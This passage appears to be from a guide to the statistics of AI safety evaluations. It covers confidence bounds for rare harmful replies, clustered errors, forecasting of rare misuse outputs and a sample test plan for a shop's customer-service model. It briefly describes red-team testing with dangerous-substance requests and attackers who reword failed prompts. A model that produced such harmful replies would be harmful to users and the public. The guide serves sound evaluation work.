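| Worst of k samples | The chance of at least one failure in k tries | Whether someone who keeps asking will get a harmful reply |

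The worst of k samples gets worse as k grows, so a worst-of-k result is hard to interpret unless k is reported. For tasks that must work every time, *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) instead reports the chance that all k attempts succeed.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against using greedy decoding just to make test results less noisy, unless users will get greedy replies too. Suppose a test consists of true-or-false questions, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. Sampling gets 66.7 percent right on average. Greedy decoding gets every question right where that chance is above one half, which is 75 percent of them, so its score is eight points too high for a service that samples. Greedy decoding also makes the variance between questions, which extra samples per question can't reduce,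 five times as large.

### Bounds for rare failures

If a failure has a probability of 0.001 per reply, about 37 percent of tests that sample 1,000 independent replies will miss it.

A clean test still limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. Setting the chance of no failures in n independent replies, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper bound on the rate p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

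If a test of 300 replies finds no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5 percent of such tests would have no failures. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.57 percent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often tests of different sizes would miss a real problem entirely:

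| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Most public safety tests can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1 percent but not one of 0.1 percent, which takes about 3,000 prompts. Showing that one version is better than another takes even more prompts. A tester needs about 3,700 for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 percent.

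These bounds apply only to prompts like those in the test. Finding no failures on plainly worded harmful requests does not bound the failure rate on disguised ones.

### Why more replies don't replace more prompts

Replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a model fails half the time on 10 percent of prompts and never on the rest, so its overall failure rate is 5 percent. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of prompts:

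| Test | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 reply each | 100 | 2.2 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 replies each | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 100 prompts, 100 replies each | 10,000 | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 reply each | 1,000 | 0.7 points |

Miller's formula explains the pattern. With n prompts and K replies to each, the variance of the estimated rate is

[Var(x) + σ²/K] / n

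where x is a prompt's own failure rate and σ² is the average variance between replies to the same prompt. Extra replies shrink only σ²/K. Extra prompts shrink everything. Repeated replies are still useful for finding prompts that fail only occasionally.

To calculate an interval:

1. Average the K scores for each prompt.
2. Divide the standard deviation of these n averages by √n to get the standard error.
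3. Take the overall average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors for a 95 percent interval.

The alternative is a cluster bootstrap. The software draws n prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the replies to each, and recalculates the average. It repeats this many times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) uses 2,000 repetitions, with 100 prompts and 100 replies to each. The Python library *evalci* (2026) also resamples whole clusters.

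Treating every reply as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, which had 15 tasks with five attempts each, the correct intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that assumed independence. Reworded versions of one prompt also belong in the same cluster. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 195 prompt identifiers corresponded to 75 separate prompts.

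The methods also need enough prompts. *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50 clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual normal approximation makes error bars too small when there are fewer than a few hundred items. If there are no failures at all, both methods above wrongly give an interval of zero width. The tester should then use the 3/n bound, where n is the number of prompts. Ten replies to each of 300 prompts, with no failures, give a bound of 1 percent, not the 0.1 percent that 3,000 independent replies would give.

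It isn't always clear what published results count. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would have received a harmful reply.

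Sampling repeated replies to each prompt is enough if only the tested prompts matter, such as a bank's 40 approved questions. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on all similar questions need wider intervals, because another set of questions might have been harder.

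### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A service that handles millions of requests will receive prompts more dangerous than any in a test of 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous the worst of them will be. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be far too small for a failure to appear in the test and still carry information. The method has four steps:

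1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to predict the highest probability among n prompts.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions. On such a line, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1 percent of test prompts have a probability of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1 percent at least 0.001. In base 10, −log p falls from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 2.25 and 1.69, so the forecast probability is 0.0056 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 0.02 for the worst of 100,000.

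Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. For the worst prompt, 72 percent of forecasts across all test sizes were that close. These forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

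Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which is quick to calculate from token probabilities but misses other wordings. A smaller test sampled at least 100 replies per prompt, and in 75 percent of cases the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't change their approach in response to the model. An attacker who rewrites each failed request breaks both assumptions. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in prompts. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that a service is safe from determined attackers, though a high one is still a good reason to add safeguards.

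Later methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that estimates the risk of a single prompt by altering the model's internal activations so that it produces harmful replies more often. The method samples from this unsafe version and corrects for the change by weighting each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search for prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies, and estimate how common such prompts are with as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts are artificial token sequences, so they present the results as a comparison between models, not as the rate users will see.

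### Retesting after a change

A new model version, system prompt or weight format calls for the full test again. For a new engine version, GPU type or cache setting, a smaller paired test is a reasonable start: the tester sends the same prompts to the old and new configurations and compares the results prompt by prompt. If r is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, the standard error of the difference is

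√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

When two configurations are tested on the same prompts, and their scores have standard errors of 1 point each and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 1 point. Using different prompts for each configuration would raise it to 1.41 points, and bringing it back to 1 point would take twice as many prompts per configuration. The tester should also count how many responses improve and how many get worse, since these changes can cancel out in the average.

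Some changes take less work to test. If only the threshold of an output filter changes, the developer can rerun the filter on saved replies instead of generating new ones.

Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed that scheduled tests are useful even when nobody has knowingly changed anything. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this. They also score real conversations after release with the procedure they used for the forecast, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

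### A test plan for a customer-service model

At Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues set a criterion before each test and used simulation only to choose candidates for a live trial. The best version of their card-support agent unnecessarily transferred 16.0 percent of simulated customers to a human, compared with 22.4 percent for the first version. If they ran 250 conversations per version, as in related tests, the standard error of this difference would be 3.5 points, so chance could explain it. The simulated customers also wrote too much. Only 22.4 percent wrote 50 words or fewer, compared with 89.0 percent of real customers. A live trial was therefore essential. In that trial, the share of cases resolved without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent than with the agent it replaced.

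The online shop could follow a similar plan. It draws 600 conversations at random from the past month, cuts each off after a customer's message, and generates five replies to each. It also writes 300 risky requests, such as demands for another customer's address or a refund that the rules forbid, and generates ten replies to each. None of the 900 prompts is a rewording of another, and nobody has used them to tune the system.

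A language model scores the 3,000 ordinary replies, and staff check 200 of its labels. Staff read all 3,000 risky replies themselves, which takes 25 hours at 30 seconds each, because an automatic scorer that missed a fifth of serious failures would raise a 1 percent bound on their rate to about 1.2 percent.

The shop sets its limits before the test. These are hypothetical results:

| Measure | Result | Upper bound | Limit | Outcome |
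|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 of 3,000 replies (3.0%) | 4.0% | 5% | Pass |
| Unnecessary transfers to staff | 270 of 3,000 replies (9.0%) | 10.8% | 10% | Test further |
| Serious failures | 0 of 300 risky prompts | 0.99% | 1% | Pass |

The bounds for ordinary replies assume that the prompt averages have standard deviations of 12 points for wrong answers and 22 points for transfers. These are 97.5 percent bounds because the plan allows one extension, which gives the model two chances to pass. For serious failures, the model has only one chance to pass, and the bound is 95 percent.

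The shop uses this rule:

- **Release** if every upper bound is below its limit.
- **Fix the system and start again with new prompts** if there is any serious failure, or if the whole interval for an ordinary measure is above its limit.
- **Otherwise, extend the test once.** If a bound is still above its limit after that, don't release.

Here the shop has to extend the test. If the transfer rate stays at 9.0 percent, the shop needs about 1,860 ordinary prompts in total to bring the upper bound below 10 percent. Generating more replies to the original 600 prompts wouldn't be enough unless most of the variation came from differences between replies to the same prompt.

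Passing the test doesn't rule out serious failures. If the shop handles 100,000 conversations a month and 2 percent of them contain a risky request, a failure rate just under 1 percent on those requests would mean almost 20 serious failures a month. Lowering that upper limit to two would take a test with about 3,000 risky prompts. For refunds, having separate software check every payment against the shop's rules, regardless of the model's reply, would be less work.
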